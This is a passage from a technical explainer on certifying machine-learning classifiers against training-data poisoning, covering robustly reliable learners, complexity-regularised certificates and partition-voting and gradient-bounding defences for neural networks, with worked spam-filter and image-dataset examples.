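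Checking for disagreement is enough when the attacker can move an item by any small amount in any direction, because a neighbourhood that spans the boundary must contain disputed points. But a discrete change, such as replacing one word in a message, could move the item from one side of the disputed band to the other without passing through it. The learner then has to check both that the hypotheses agree on each possible original and that all the possible originals have the same label.

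### When test items come from another distribution

The efficient learner's certificates, like those of the agreement rule, stay correct when the test items come from a new distribution, provided the same separator determines their labels. The learner needs log-concave training data to ensure that ŵ is close to w*, but once ŵ is close, an item's certificate depends only on its position.

This holds even if the old and new distributions have no items in common. Balcan and colleagues point out that several standard measures of the difference between distributions are then at their maximum, so error bounds based on them are vacuous.

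Coverage can change when new items come from a different distribution than the training data. Balcan and colleagues adapted the disagreement coefficient to this shift and proved that it is at most of order √d · log(d/ε) when both distributions are isotropic and log-concave. The coverage lost to poisoning on the new items is at most this coefficient times 2η + ε. For such distributions, the bound therefore depends on the dimension and the poisoning budget as it would without a shift, apart from logarithmic factors.

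The distribution can also depart slightly from log-concavity, with β measuring how far. The density between two points can be as low as e^(−β) times the minimum that log-concavity requires. In 100 dimensions, β can be at most about 0.0026, so the density can fall short of that minimum by roughly a quarter of one per cent.

Coverage can change much more if the new items have a different average. In the earlier Gaussian example with d = 100, η = 1% and ε = 0.1%, guaranteed coverage is 51%. If all new items shift two standard deviations to one side, perpendicular to the boundary, fewer of them fall in the disputed band, and coverage rises to about 91%.

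If the items instead shift by ten standard deviations parallel to the boundary, coverage falls to about 35%, even though they are no closer to the boundary on average. The disputed band is a wedge that widens with distance from the origin, because a tilted boundary moves steadily further from the true one. An owner can detect such a shift without labels by measuring the share of recent items that the filter still certifies.

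## When the hypothesis class is too small or too flexible

The correctness certificates described so far assume that the true function belongs to the hypothesis class. If the class is too small to include it, certified labels can be wrong. A larger class is more likely to include the true function, but the learner may then be unable to certify any labels.

### A class that is too small

In this example, the filter is trained on 100 messages with scores from 0.5 to 99.5. Messages from 50 to 98 are spam, and all others are legitimate, including those above 98, which are security bulletins that quote spam at length. The owner wrongly assumes that every message above some threshold is spam. Nobody has tampered with the data, and the owner requires protection against five altered examples.

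A threshold of 50 mislabels only the two bulletins in the training set, at 98.5 and 99.5. A new bulletin then arrives with a score of 99. The best threshold that labels it spam makes two mistakes. Any threshold that labels it legitimate must be above 99, so it mislabels all 48 spam messages. The learner therefore outputs "spam" with a budget of 47. This label is wrong, even though nobody attacked the filter and the certificate appears to tolerate corruption of nearly half the training set.

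The owner gets no warning, because the best fit makes only two mistakes and would have to make more than five to contradict the owner's assumptions. The owner can't tell two correctly labeled bulletins from two false labels. More data exposes the problem only if the attacker's budget stays small. Among 10,000 messages, about 200 would be bulletins, and 200 mistakes would contradict an assumption of at most five altered examples but not one of at most 5%, or 500 examples.

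The wrong class also weakens protection against real attacks elsewhere. Suppose a spammer gets the five spam messages with scores from 50.5 to 54.5 relabelled as legitimate, and then sends spam with a score of 51. The best threshold that labels the new message legitimate is 55, which makes two mistakes, both on bulletins. The best threshold that labels it spam makes six, four on relabelled messages and two on bulletins. The learner therefore outputs "legitimate" with a budget of 5. This certificate is false even though the spammer altered only five examples, because the mistakes on bulletins also count towards the number the budget allows.

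### Allowing for imperfect hypotheses

Balcan and colleagues extended their learner to the agnostic setting, where every hypothesis makes some errors on clean data. The owner supplies a tolerance ν, which is the largest error that a good hypothesis may have on the clean sample. A learner is ν-tolerably robustly reliable if the following holds at every test point x:

If the output is (y, η), every hypothesis in H labels x as y whenever it has error at most ν on some sample within η of S′.

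The learner keeps all hypotheses with error at most η + ν on the received sample and predicts where they agree. A hypothesis that makes at most νm mistakes on the clean sample makes at most (η + ν)m on the received one, so the learner keeps it. The program can use the same ERM runs as before and subtract ν from each budget.

With ν = 2%, the spam at 51 gets "legitimate" with a budget of 3 instead of 5. The spammer altered five examples, so the certificate no longer covers the attack, and an owner who requires a budget of 5 treats the message as uncertified. The bulletin at 99 still gets "spam", now with a budget of 45. Every threshold with a low error labels it spam, so choosing among thresholds more cautiously cannot correct the label.

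The extension therefore guarantees that a certified label matches the good hypotheses, but not that it is correct. Because the learner certifies a label only where all the good hypotheses agree, a certified label is wrong only where every one of them is wrong. An attacker within the budget cannot make the learner certify a wrong label for any other item.

If the best hypothesis has error at most ν on the clean sample, it gives the same wrong label wherever the learner certifies one. The share of all items that the learner wrongly certifies is therefore at most the share that the best hypothesis mislabels. The error rate among certified items can be higher. If the best hypothesis mislabels 2% of all items and the learner certifies 40%, up to 5% of certified labels could be wrong.

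Coverage under attack has an exact formula here too, because Balcan and colleagues proved that the best possible learner guarantees certificates at exactly the points where all hypotheses with error at most 2η + ν on the clean sample agree. At any other point x, the relabelling attack from the realizable setting still blocks the certificate. The attacker picks a hypothesis h₁ with error at most 2η + ν that labels x differently from a good hypothesis h*, finds up to 2ηm examples that h₁ gets wrong and h* gets right, and flips the labels of half of them.

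In the bulletin example, with η = 5% and ν = 2%, these are the thresholds with at most 12 mistakes. They run from 40 to 60. Guaranteed coverage is 80%, as it was when a threshold fitted the data perfectly. The two training scores above 98 count towards this coverage, but their certified labels are wrong.

### Setting the tolerance

The owner has to supply ν. If ν is too low, the learner may discard the best hypothesis, as it did with the spam at 51. If ν is too high, coverage falls. With a tolerance of 10% in the bulletin example, the learner allows for thresholds with up to 20 mistakes on the clean sample, and guaranteed coverage drops to 64%.

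The learner can calculate a safe tolerance from the received sample. If the best hypothesis on that sample has error e, undoing the attack adds at most η to its error, so the best hypothesis on the clean sample has error at most e + η. In the example, e is 2% and the attacker's budget η is 5%, so a tolerance of 7% is certain to be high enough if the attacker kept within that budget. With a tolerance of 7%, the learner certifies 80% of messages on the untampered sample, compared with 90% at the correct tolerance of 2%.

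An owner may instead know ν*, the error of the best hypothesis on all items. Its error on a particular sample can be higher by chance, so Balcan and colleagues run the learner with a tolerance of 2ν*. With a sample of order (d + ln(1/γ))/ν*², where d is the VC dimension, the learner's certificates agree with the best hypothesis with probability at least 1 − γ, and

average guaranteed coverage ≥ (1 − 2γ) · P(Agree(H(2η + 3ν*))),

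where H(r) is the set of hypotheses with error at most r on all items. For thresholds with the bulletins, a budget of 5% and γ = 1%, this guarantees about 71% coverage. The sample size is about 14,000, ignoring the constant factor.

The agnostic setting also covers outcomes that no function of the features could predict. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, evenly spread, and applicants above 50 usually repay while those below usually default. Each applicant does the opposite with probability p. Moving the threshold past a share s of applicants raises its error by only (1 − 2p)s, because the moved threshold is still right about a fraction p of them. The attacker can therefore make thresholds plausible up to a share 2η/(1 − 2p) of applicants away from the best one on each side. With a budget of 5% and ν = p, guaranteed coverage is 80% without noise, 75% when p is 10%, 50% when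 p is 30% and zero when p is 40%.

A bank can certify this weaker kind of correctness. A certified "will repay" means that repayment is the more likely outcome under every good threshold. When p is 30%, three in ten applicants with that certificate still default.

### A class that is too flexible

To certify bulletins correctly, the owner needs a class that contains the true rule. Suppose the owner allows any function instead of only thresholds. The class then contains the true rule, but it also contains a function that agrees with the true rule everywhere except at the new message. Both fit the clean data perfectly, so the learner must abstain on every new message, no matter how many similar messages it has seen or how small the attacker's budget is.

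*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learning* points out that this happens even when one explanation of the data is much simpler or more natural than the other. The agreement rule gives both explanations equal weight, whereas a person who saw a message at 75 surrounded by dozens of spam messages would call it spam and dismiss a rule that made an exception for that one message.

Blum and Saless (2026), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners*, let the owner rank explanations. The owner chooses a complexity measure C, which gives each function a number that is higher for less natural functions. The learner takes a test point x and a budget b and outputs a label y with two complexity levels, c_low and c_high, that satisfy two conditions:

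- Some function of complexity c_low makes at most b mistakes on the received sample and labels x as y.
- No function of complexity below c_high makes at most b mistakes on the received sample and labels x differently.

If the attacker added at most b examples, the true function makes at most b mistakes on the received sample. If its complexity is also below c_high, the second condition rules out every label except y, so y is correct. The lower level, c_low, is how complex an explanation the learner needed to give that label. The learner abstains when c_high is no greater than c_low.

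For a measure that depends only on the function, the generic algorithm has two steps:

1. Find the simplest function that makes at most b mistakes on the received sample. Its complexity is c_low, and its label for x is y.
2. Find the simplest function that makes at most b mistakes and gives x the other label. Its complexity is c_high.

The program runs the first step once but must repeat the second for every test point. If it has a procedure that finds the simplest function within a mistake budget, it can force the other label by adding copies of x, as it did with ERM, but now b + 1 copies are enough.

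This learner is the best possible. Suppose the owner believes that the true function has complexity at most c. Blum and Saless proved that a learner can certify x for this owner only if all functions of complexity at most c with at most b mistakes agree about x. If two of these functions disagree, one of them contradicts whichever label the learner picks, so c_high cannot exceed c. The generic algorithm certifies every point where they all agree, for all values of c at once, so the owner can train the filter before choosing c.

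### Counting switches

For items on a line, a natural measure is the number of alternations, meaning how many times a function switches labels from one end to the other. A threshold switches once, and the true rule in the bulletin example switches twice, at 50 and 98.

For the new bulletin at 99 and a budget of 5, the simplest adequate rule is a threshold, which labels it spam. The simplest adequate rule that labels it legitimate has two switches. The output is therefore "spam" with levels 1 and 2, which means the label is guaranteed only if the true rule has fewer than two switches. The label is still wrong, but the output now includes the false assumption behind it. An owner who thinks two switches are plausible treats the message as uncertified.

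The learner's output depends on the budget. With a budget of 0, the learner cannot dismiss the bulletins in the training set. It labels the new bulletin legitimate, with levels 2 and 4, because calling it spam would take two more switches. With a budget of 1, either label would take two switches, so the learner abstains. With budgets from 2 to 47, it outputs "spam" with levels 1 and 2.

Dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones, lets the learner compute all this without retraining. The program sorts the training points and works through them from the left. For each point and each number of mistakes up to b, it records the fewest switches a rule can have made so far if it labels that point spam, and the fewest if it labels it legitimate. It computes each entry from the entries for the previous point, adding one mistake if the rule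 contradicts a training label and one switch if the rule changes label between neighbouring points. The program then builds the same kind of table from the right.

When a new message arrives, the program looks up its two neighbours and tries every way of dividing the b mistakes between the left and right sides. If the neighbours have the same label, giving the new message that label adds no switches, and giving it the other label adds two. If the neighbours have different labels, either label adds one. For the bulletin at 99 with a budget of 1, the program can treat the label of the neighbour at 98.5 as the mistake. The left side then ends in spam after one switch, the right side is legitimate with no switches, and joining them adds one more whichever label the new message gets, so both labels need two switches.

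Once the program has located the neighbours, the time per message is proportional to b and does not depend on the size of the training set. If the program reports results for all budgets up to some maximum by trying every division, the time is proportional to the square of that maximum. Blum and Saless showed that a faster method of combining the tables reduces the exponent from 2 to about 1.5, provided the numbers of switches are not much larger than the budgets.

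Blum and Saless illustrate the output with a test point among 16 training points, seven positive and nine negative. No rule with fewer than seven switches fits all 16 perfectly.

| Budget b | Label | c_low | c_high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Positive | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | Positive | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | Positive | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | Positive | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Positive | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Positive | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | Abstain | 1 | 1 |
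| 7 or 8 | Negative | 0 | 1 |
| 9 to 16 | Abstain | 0 | 0 |

(The original has 1 in the last row, but with nine mistakes allowed, a rule with no switches can give either label.)

Suppose the owner believes that the true rule has at most three switches. At a budget of 3, the owner can certify the positive label, because any rule that labels the point negative needs four switches. At a budget of 4, the owner cannot, because a rule with three switches could label the point negative. At a budget of 0 or 1, c_low is above 3, so no rule the owner considers possible fits the data. Either the attacker added more examples than the budget allows or the true rule has more than three switches.

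### What a looser limit costs

The table shows how the results in the bulletin example depend on the limit. These results are for the untampered sample with a budget of 5, if new messages have the same 100 scores as the training messages.

| Most switches the owner allows | Certified correctly | Certified wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

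With a limit of 2, the disputed scores are the three lowest, the ten nearest the switch at 50, and the seven highest. The lowest scores are disputed because a rule can treat the bulletins as two false examples, which saves a switch, and then use that switch to label up to three low-scoring messages spam.

With a limit of 3, a rule that dismisses the bulletins has two unused switches. These are enough to put a tiny exception around any message in the range, which adds at most one mistake. Setting the limit one switch higher than necessary therefore reduces coverage from 80% to zero.

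When the limit equals the true number of switches c, coverage improves with more data. Blum and Saless's proof gives explicit constants for the sample size of order (b + 1)c/ε mentioned earlier. For coverage of 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ,

m ≥ 2c · (2(b + 1) + 8 ln(2c/δ)) / ε

clean examples are enough, if at least ε/(2c) of the items lie on each side of every switch. For the bulletin example, with two switches, a budget of 5, ε = 8% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 2,350 messages. A smaller ε needs more messages, but the formula does not work for a larger one here, because only 2% of messages lie above the switch at 98.

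A looser limit also makes a certificate harder to justify to someone else, because the proof may need more training examples. *Proofs as Explanations* relates the number of examples in a proof to the class's hollow star number, which is the size of the largest set of labelled points that no hypothesis fits but that some hypothesis fits once any one point is dropped. Blum and colleagues proved that a version of this number adjusted for the budget exactly determines how many examples a proof may need. For rules with at most c switches, the largest such set on clean data consists of c + 2 points with alternating labels. One of them is the test point with its wrong label, and the other c + 1 are the training examples in the proof.

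With a budget of b, replacing each of these examples with a group of b + 1 is enough, because a rule that makes at most b mistakes must label at least one message in every group correctly. If the limit is 2 switches and the budget is 5, the owner can certify a message at 70 as spam by showing six legitimate messages below 50, six spam messages between 50 and 70, and six more spam messages between 70 and 98. Any rule that labels the new message legitimate and makes at most five mistakes would need three switches, which is over the limit.

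Counting switches can give a one-message exception the same complexity as a broad region. Blum and Saless also consider interval probability mass, a measure that penalises short intervals. An interval containing k of the n training points scores n/(k + 1), and a rule's complexity is the sum of its intervals' scores. In the bulletin example, the true rule scores about 37, nearly all of it from the two bulletins, while any rule with a one-message exception scores more than 50. The owner could therefore allow for the bulletins and still rule out one-message exceptions, though not all three-message exceptions. The algorithm for this measure uses larger tables that also record where the current interval began, and it assumes an attacker who flips labels.

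### Distance to the nearest change of label

Most data do not lie on a line, but the owner may still be able to measure the distance between any two items. A function's local margin at a test point x is then the distance from x to the nearest point that the function labels differently. The function's complexity at x is 1 divided by this margin, so a function is unnatural if its label changes very close to x. With this measure, the owner can allow every possible function and still get certificates.

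The learner computes the levels directly. If a function labels x positive and makes at most b mistakes, it must label at least one of the b + 1 nearest negative examples correctly, so its margin cannot exceed the distance from x to the (b + 1)st nearest negative example. A function achieves this margin if it labels everything closer to x than that example positive and follows the training labels elsewhere.

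Suppose four positive examples lie at distances 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 from x, and four negative ones at 3, 3.5, 4 and 5. With a budget of 1, the largest margin is 3.5 for a positive label (the distance to the second-nearest negative example) and 1.2 for a negative label (the distance to the second-nearest positive one). The learner outputs "positive" with c_low = 1/3.5 ≈ 0.29 and c_high = 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83.

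The positive label for x is correct if at most one example is false and the true label is the same everywhere within a distance of 1.2 of x. If x were negative, every point within that distance would be negative too, so the two nearest positive examples would both have to be false.

| Budget b | Largest margin if positive | Largest margin if negative | "Positive" is correct if the true margin is more than |
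|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | No limit | No limit | Abstain |

If these eight examples are the clean sample, an attacker who adds one example can do little. A fake negative example right next to x would make the negative example at 3 the second-nearest, instead of the one at 3.5, and raise c_low to 0.33. No added example can lower c_high, because extra positive examples can only bring the second-nearest positive example closer. An owner who believes the true margin at x is between 1.2 and 3 keeps the certificate whatever the attacker adds.

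The program needs no training. It only measures the distance from x to each training example and sorts the results. For each label, however many there are, it finds the (b + 1)st nearest example with a different label. It predicts the label with the largest margin, and the runner-up determines c_high.

A larger budget can change the label. In Blum and Saless's example, the learner abstains at a budget of 0, outputs "positive" from 1 to 6 and "negative" from 7 to 16. These outputs are consistent because each covers a different range of margins. The positive label at a budget of 6 requires a true margin of more than 1, and the negative label at a budget of 7 requires one of more than 2. An owner who believes the margin is more than 2 and allows for seven false examples has good reason to prefer "negative". If the owner allows for only six, no function with such a margin fits the data.

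### A margin around every example

Local margin does not depend on how a function labels the rest of the data. A function's global margin is the smallest distance from any genuine training example, or from the test point, to a point that the function labels differently. Since the owner does not know which examples are genuine, the learner may discard up to b examples and keep those that allow the largest margin.

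Suppose the training set has legitimate messages with scores 10, 20 and 30 and spam messages with scores 33, 60 and 70. A new message has a score of 48, and the budget is 1. A boundary must separate messages with different labels, so the margin can be at most half the distance between the closest such pair. The messages at 30 and 33 are only 3 apart, so the learner gets the largest margin by discarding the one at 33. If the new message is spam, the closest pair is then 30 and 48, which allows a margin of 9. If it is legitimate, the closest pair is 48 and 60, which allows a margin of 6. The learner outputs "spam", which is correct if at most one example is false and the true function has a global margin of more than 6.

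With a budget of 0, the learner must keep the pair at 30 and 33, which limits the margin to 1.5 whichever label the new message gets. It therefore abstains on this message and on every other message that isn't close to an example with the other label. One such pair anywhere in the data can prevent the learner from certifying predictions far from it, which cannot happen with local margin.

To find the fewest examples it must discard to achieve a given margin r on larger datasets, the program builds a graph in which each example is a node and an edge joins any two examples that have different labels and are less than 2r apart. It must discard at least one example from each joined pair, so the smallest set it can discard is a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. Finding a minimum vertex cover is intractable for graphs in general.

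With two labels, every edge joins a positive example to a negative one. In such a graph, the minimum vertex cover is the same size as the maximum matching, the largest set of edges that share no nodes. Fast algorithms can find a maximum matching.

Labelling the test point positive forces the learner to discard every negative example within 2r of it, and labelling it negative does the same for positive examples. In the example with six messages, if the margin r is 7, then 2r is 14. Edges join 33 to 30 and 33 to 20, and discarding 33 removes both. If the new message is legitimate, the learner must also discard the spam message at 60, and two discards exceed the budget. If the new message is spam, no legitimate message is within 14 of it, so discarding 33 is enough.

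The program prepares the graphs in advance. It sorts all pairs of examples with different labels by distance and adds them one at a time, updating the matching after each, until its size exceeds b. For a new message, it runs a binary search over the stored margins. At each margin, it counts the examples that the message's label would force out. If there are more than b, that margin is impossible. Otherwise, the program repairs the stored matching with at most one update for each of those examples. This is fastest for messages with few close neighbours of the other label.

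With three or more labels, the edges no longer run between just two groups, and Blum and Saless proved that finding the optimal levels is NP-hard. Their proof starts from minimum vertex cover, which is NP-hard even on graphs where every node has three edges. Apart from trivial cases, three colours are enough to colour such a graph so that joined nodes differ, and the colours become labels. Each node becomes an item with one coordinate per edge, equal to 1 if the edge touches the node and 0 otherwise. Joined nodes then differ in four coordinates, and unjoined nodes differ in six. A margin that joins items four apart but not six apart therefore recreates the original graph, so a learner that could find the optimal levels could also solve minimum vertex cover.

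A learner can still issue valid certificates in this case, but fewer of them. In any graph, a vertex cover is at least as large as the maximum matching, which a program can find efficiently. If the matching implies that every other label would require discarding more than b examples, the learner can safely certify the remaining label.

Other complexity measures also have fast algorithms for special cases but slow ones in general. For example, degree is a natural measure of complexity for functions given by the sign of a polynomial. Blum and Saless's algorithm for this measure relies on a procedure that finds the lowest-degree polynomial within the mistake budget, and it runs that procedure again for every test point. They acknowledge that their guarantees can in general require a great deal of computation.

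### Choosing the complexity limit

A regularised certificate is only as reliable as the owner's belief about how complex the true function can be. The owner can tell from the data that a limit is too low if it is below c_low, because then no function within the limit fits the sample with at most b mistakes. But the owner can't confirm from the data that a limit is high enough, because some function of complexity c_high gives the other label and also makes at most b mistakes, so the training set can't be used to rule it out.

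In the bulletin example, one owner allows a single switch and certifies the new bulletin as spam, while another allows two and abstains. Both have the same 100 messages and the same budget of 5, and the sample gives no reason to prefer either choice. The owners have to choose the number of switches from their knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that the company receives security bulletins.

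The worst way to set the limit is to take it from the data, using the complexity of the simplest rule that fits. If the attacker stayed within the budget, the true function also fits, so the simplest rule is never more complex than the true function and is often simpler. When it is simpler, the limit excludes the true function. In the example, this method gives a limit of one switch and certifies every bulletin as spam. A larger budget makes the problem worse because it lets simpler rules fit.

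The choice of measure matters as much as the limit. For the bulletin at 99 and a budget of 1, the learner abstains if it counts switches. If it uses local margin, it outputs "legitimate" with a certificate that assumes the true rule does not change within 0.5 of the bulletin's score. The nearest change is at 98, so the certificate is correct. At a budget of 5, local margin gives "spam", and the certificate assumes no change within 6.5 of the score. The change at 98 violates that assumption.

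Margins also depend on the units. If the filter uses both a suspicion score and the message's length, measuring length in bytes instead of kilobytes multiplies differences in length by 1,000 and can change which examples are nearest. The owner has to choose the scale before a margin of 1.2 can be interpreted. The number of switches along a single feature does not depend on the scale.

Honest labelling mistakes also count towards b, because the proof requires that the true function contradict at most b examples, whatever the cause. If users mislabel 1% of 10,000 messages, the owner needs to set b to about 100 before allowing for any attack.

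A trusted label can show that a limit on complexity is too low even when ordinary training data cannot. If the owner checks one bulletin at 99 and finds it legitimate, any threshold that agrees must mislabel 48 spam messages. That exceeds a budget of 5, so every threshold is ruled out. But no number of trusted labels can show that a limit is high enough, because a more complicated function always fits the same labels and differs somewhere else.

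## Neural networks: certificates from voting and from bounds on training

A neural network passes an item's features through layers of weighted sums and predicts the label with the highest final score. Large networks can often fit the same training set while giving a new item either label, in which case the agreement rule abstains. Even with a limit on complexity, ordinary training can't rule out that some network within the limit would support the other label.

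Certified neural networks therefore usually rely on stability certificates, which apply only to the training program the owner uses. The owner treats any prediction certified for less than the required budget as an abstention.

### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the best-known way to certify neural networks against added and removed examples:

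1. Sort the training examples into k parts with a hash function, which computes a number from each example.
2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Let each network vote on the new item, and predict the label with the most votes. Settle ties by a fixed order of the labels.

Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. Hanneke and colleagues use the same fact to keep their voting learner's average error low. Here, the vote count also determines how many such changes each prediction is certified to withstand.

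Suppose 50 networks vote on a message, with 38 votes for "spam", 9 for "newsletter" and 3 for "personal". An attacker who alters a part can at best move one vote from "spam" to "newsletter", which narrows the gap of 29 by two. After 14 altered parts, "spam" still wins by 24 to 23. A fifteenth could make it lose by 23 to 24. The certificate therefore covers 14 altered parts. In general, if the top two labels have n₁ and n₂ votes, the budget is

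(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down,

after subtracting one from the gap if the tie rule favours the runner-up. The attacker may know the hash function and choose which parts to alter, because the calculation already assumes the worst choice.

Replacing one training example can change two votes, because the original disappears from one part and the hash function may put its replacement in another. The certificate for 14 altered parts therefore covers 14 additions or removals but only seven replacements.

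The hash value must depend only on the example. If the program split the file by position, inserting one message at the top would push a different message across each boundary and could change all 50 votes. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part, which makes the networks' mistakes less alike and the vote more accurate.

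### What voting has certified

Levine and Feizi tested their method on three sets of images: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (about 39,000 German traffic signs in 43 classes). They measured certified accuracy, the share of test items that the vote labels correctly and certifies at a given budget. The attacker may use the whole budget against each test item separately. The median budget in the table is the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%.

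| Dataset | Attacker can | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Median budget | Total training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Add or remove | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | Add or remove | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| MNIST | Flip labels | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 | 8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
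| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 0.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |
| GTSRB | Add or remove | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | Flip labels | 400 | 95.8% | 176 | 5.2 hours |

With k parts, no certificate can exceed k/2, so large budgets require many parts, which leaves each network with fewer training images. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, each network trains on about 1,000 images and gets 56% of test images right on its own. With 1,000 parts, each network trains on about 50 images and gets 23% right. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, but not enough to certify half the test images at any budget.

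Label flipping is easier to withstand because the attacker does not change the images. The program can learn visual features from all the images without their labels, then train only a simple final classifier on each part. Trained on 50 labels each, these classifiers get 76% of CIFAR-10 images right. The times for label flipping exclude the feature training, which the program does once.

Protection against added or removed photographs is therefore very limited. Nine of 50,000 is 0.018%, and it covers only four replacements.

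*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task needs at least n clean examples for accurate predictions, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this is true, partition voting is optimal up to a constant factor, provided each part's learner needs as few examples as possible. Better learners would then increase the number of poisoned examples tolerated more than better voting rules would.

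Splitting the data is particularly damaging when the examples are linked. A graph neural network might classify research papers using their citations, and splitting removes many of those links. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that when the labels of one citation network are split into 100 parts, accuracy without an attack drops to just over 20%. The paper's method restores it to about 70–80%. When the attacker can alter both labels and links, the data can be split into only about ten parts, and almost no useful certified accuracy remains against even one change.

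### How often certified predictions are wrong

The owner can measure coverage on unlabelled items but needs trusted labels to measure certified accuracy.

Stability alone doesn't make a label correct, but it does limit how many certified labels can be wrong. Let e be the error rate of the model that the program would have trained on clean data, and let c be the coverage at budget b. If the attacker stayed within the budget, every certified label is the one the clean model would have given. A certified label can therefore be wrong only where the clean model is wrong, so wrong certified labels make up at most a share e of all items. Dividing by the share that is certified gives

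error rate among certified predictions ≤ e / c.

If the clean model's error is 10% and coverage is 60%, at most about 17% of certified predictions are wrong. The error rate among certified predictions reaches this limit only if the certified items include all the clean model's mistakes. It is 10% if mistakes are equally common among certified and uncertified items, and lower if the networks tend to split their votes on the items they get wrong.

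The formula uses the coverage that remains after the attack. If an attack within the budget reduces coverage from 60% to 20%, the limit rises from 17% to 50%, because the remaining certified predictions may still include every mistake. At 10% coverage, the limit is 100%, so it is useless to the owner.

The owner may not know e because they have never had a clean training set. If they have trusted labelled test items, they can measure the error rate among certified predictions directly by dividing certified accuracy by coverage and subtracting the result from one. For example, if coverage is 60% and certified accuracy is 54%, the error rate is 10%.

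Papers often report certified accuracy without coverage. In Levine and Feizi's label-flipping test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, certified accuracy is 50% at 392 flips, and the vote mislabels 11% of images. Coverage is therefore between 50% and 61%, and up to 18% of certified predictions could be wrong. For nine additions or removals with 50 parts, coverage is between 50% and 80%, and up to 37% of certified predictions could be wrong.

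### Random subsets and random labels

Bagging, a related method, trains each network on an independently drawn random subset, so one poisoned example can affect several networks. Suppose each subset contains 1,000 of 100,000 messages, and the attacker replaces 40. A subset has a 67% chance of containing none of the 40, so the attacker can change the votes of networks trained on about 33% of possible subsets. If 90% of all networks would vote "spam" without the attack, at least 57% still do after it, and "spam" keeps its majority.

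The program can train only some of the possible networks, so it estimates the 90% from a sample. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore describes bagging's guarantees as probabilistic, whereas partition voting's are certain. Levine and Feizi also found that their median budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were larger than those published for bagging at the time. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which uses overlapping subsets in a fixed pattern, so its certificates don't depend on chance.

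Randomised smoothing keeps the whole training set but flips each label at random with a fixed probability, then returns the label predicted most often over all the random flips. A few false labels make little difference among many random ones. For linear classifiers, a program can calculate a certificate without training thousands of models. Levine and Feizi report that the earlier smoothing method certified a median of 175 label flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 392 for their vote. On MNIST, the smoothing method's accuracy was below 60% even without an attack.

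### Counting the flips behind each vote

Partition voting assumes that one altered example can always change a network's vote, which is too pessimistic if the network was trained on thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label flips each vote can withstand.

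Suppose that, in the vote of 38 to 9 to 3, changing any network's vote takes at least three false labels. The attacker has to change 15 votes, which takes at least 45 false labels, so the certificate covers 44 false labels instead of 14. When the number of false labels needed differs between networks, the program has to find the smallest total that could change the result. Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed that it can do this in time proportional to the square of the number of parts for each label.

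To count the flips, the method uses networks of infinite width, a mathematical limit in which training has a simple formula. With two labels and strong regularisation (a penalty that stops the model from fitting individual examples too closely), each training example pushes the score towards its own label, with a weight that depends on its similarity to the new item. Suppose five examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and −2 to the score for "spam", for a total of 12. Flipping an example's label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the largest lowers the total to 2, and then flipping the next largest lowers it to −6, so the prediction can withstand one flip but not two. Flipping the largest contributions first is always the attacker's best strategy, so the certificate is exact.

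The formula only approximates a real network's output, and the gap between them shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the network's width.

Using this method, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that splitting the data into many parts can reduce robustness. On CIFAR-10, a strongly regularised model certified a median of 219 label flips with ten parts but 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median fell from 356 flips with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation, using more parts increased robustness, because a few false labels could then change the predictions of even a model trained on plenty of data.

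A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's vote cannot certify more than 500 flips, because it has 1,000 parts. But their median of 392 flips is higher than the single model's 219, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median only over correctly classified images, which favours the newer method. The two tests used the same kind of image features but different classifiers.

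The new certificates also take longer to compute than simple vote counting, which takes almost no time once the networks have made their predictions. On CIFAR-10, the average time per test image rises from about five seconds with 50 parts to nearly two minutes with 500.

### Bounding every step of training

An owner may prefer to train one network instead of hundreds. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies an ordinary training run by calculating, for each weight, a range that contains every value an attacker could cause.

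Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one how a small change in every weight would affect the network's error (the gradient), and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the average error. The certified version does the same with ranges:

1. Start with the exact initial weights, so each range is a single number.
2. For each example in the batch, calculate the range of gradients that the possible weights could produce.
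3. Calculate the highest and lowest average gradient that an attacker could cause by altering up to n examples.
4. Move both ends of each weight's range accordingly, and go on to the next batch.

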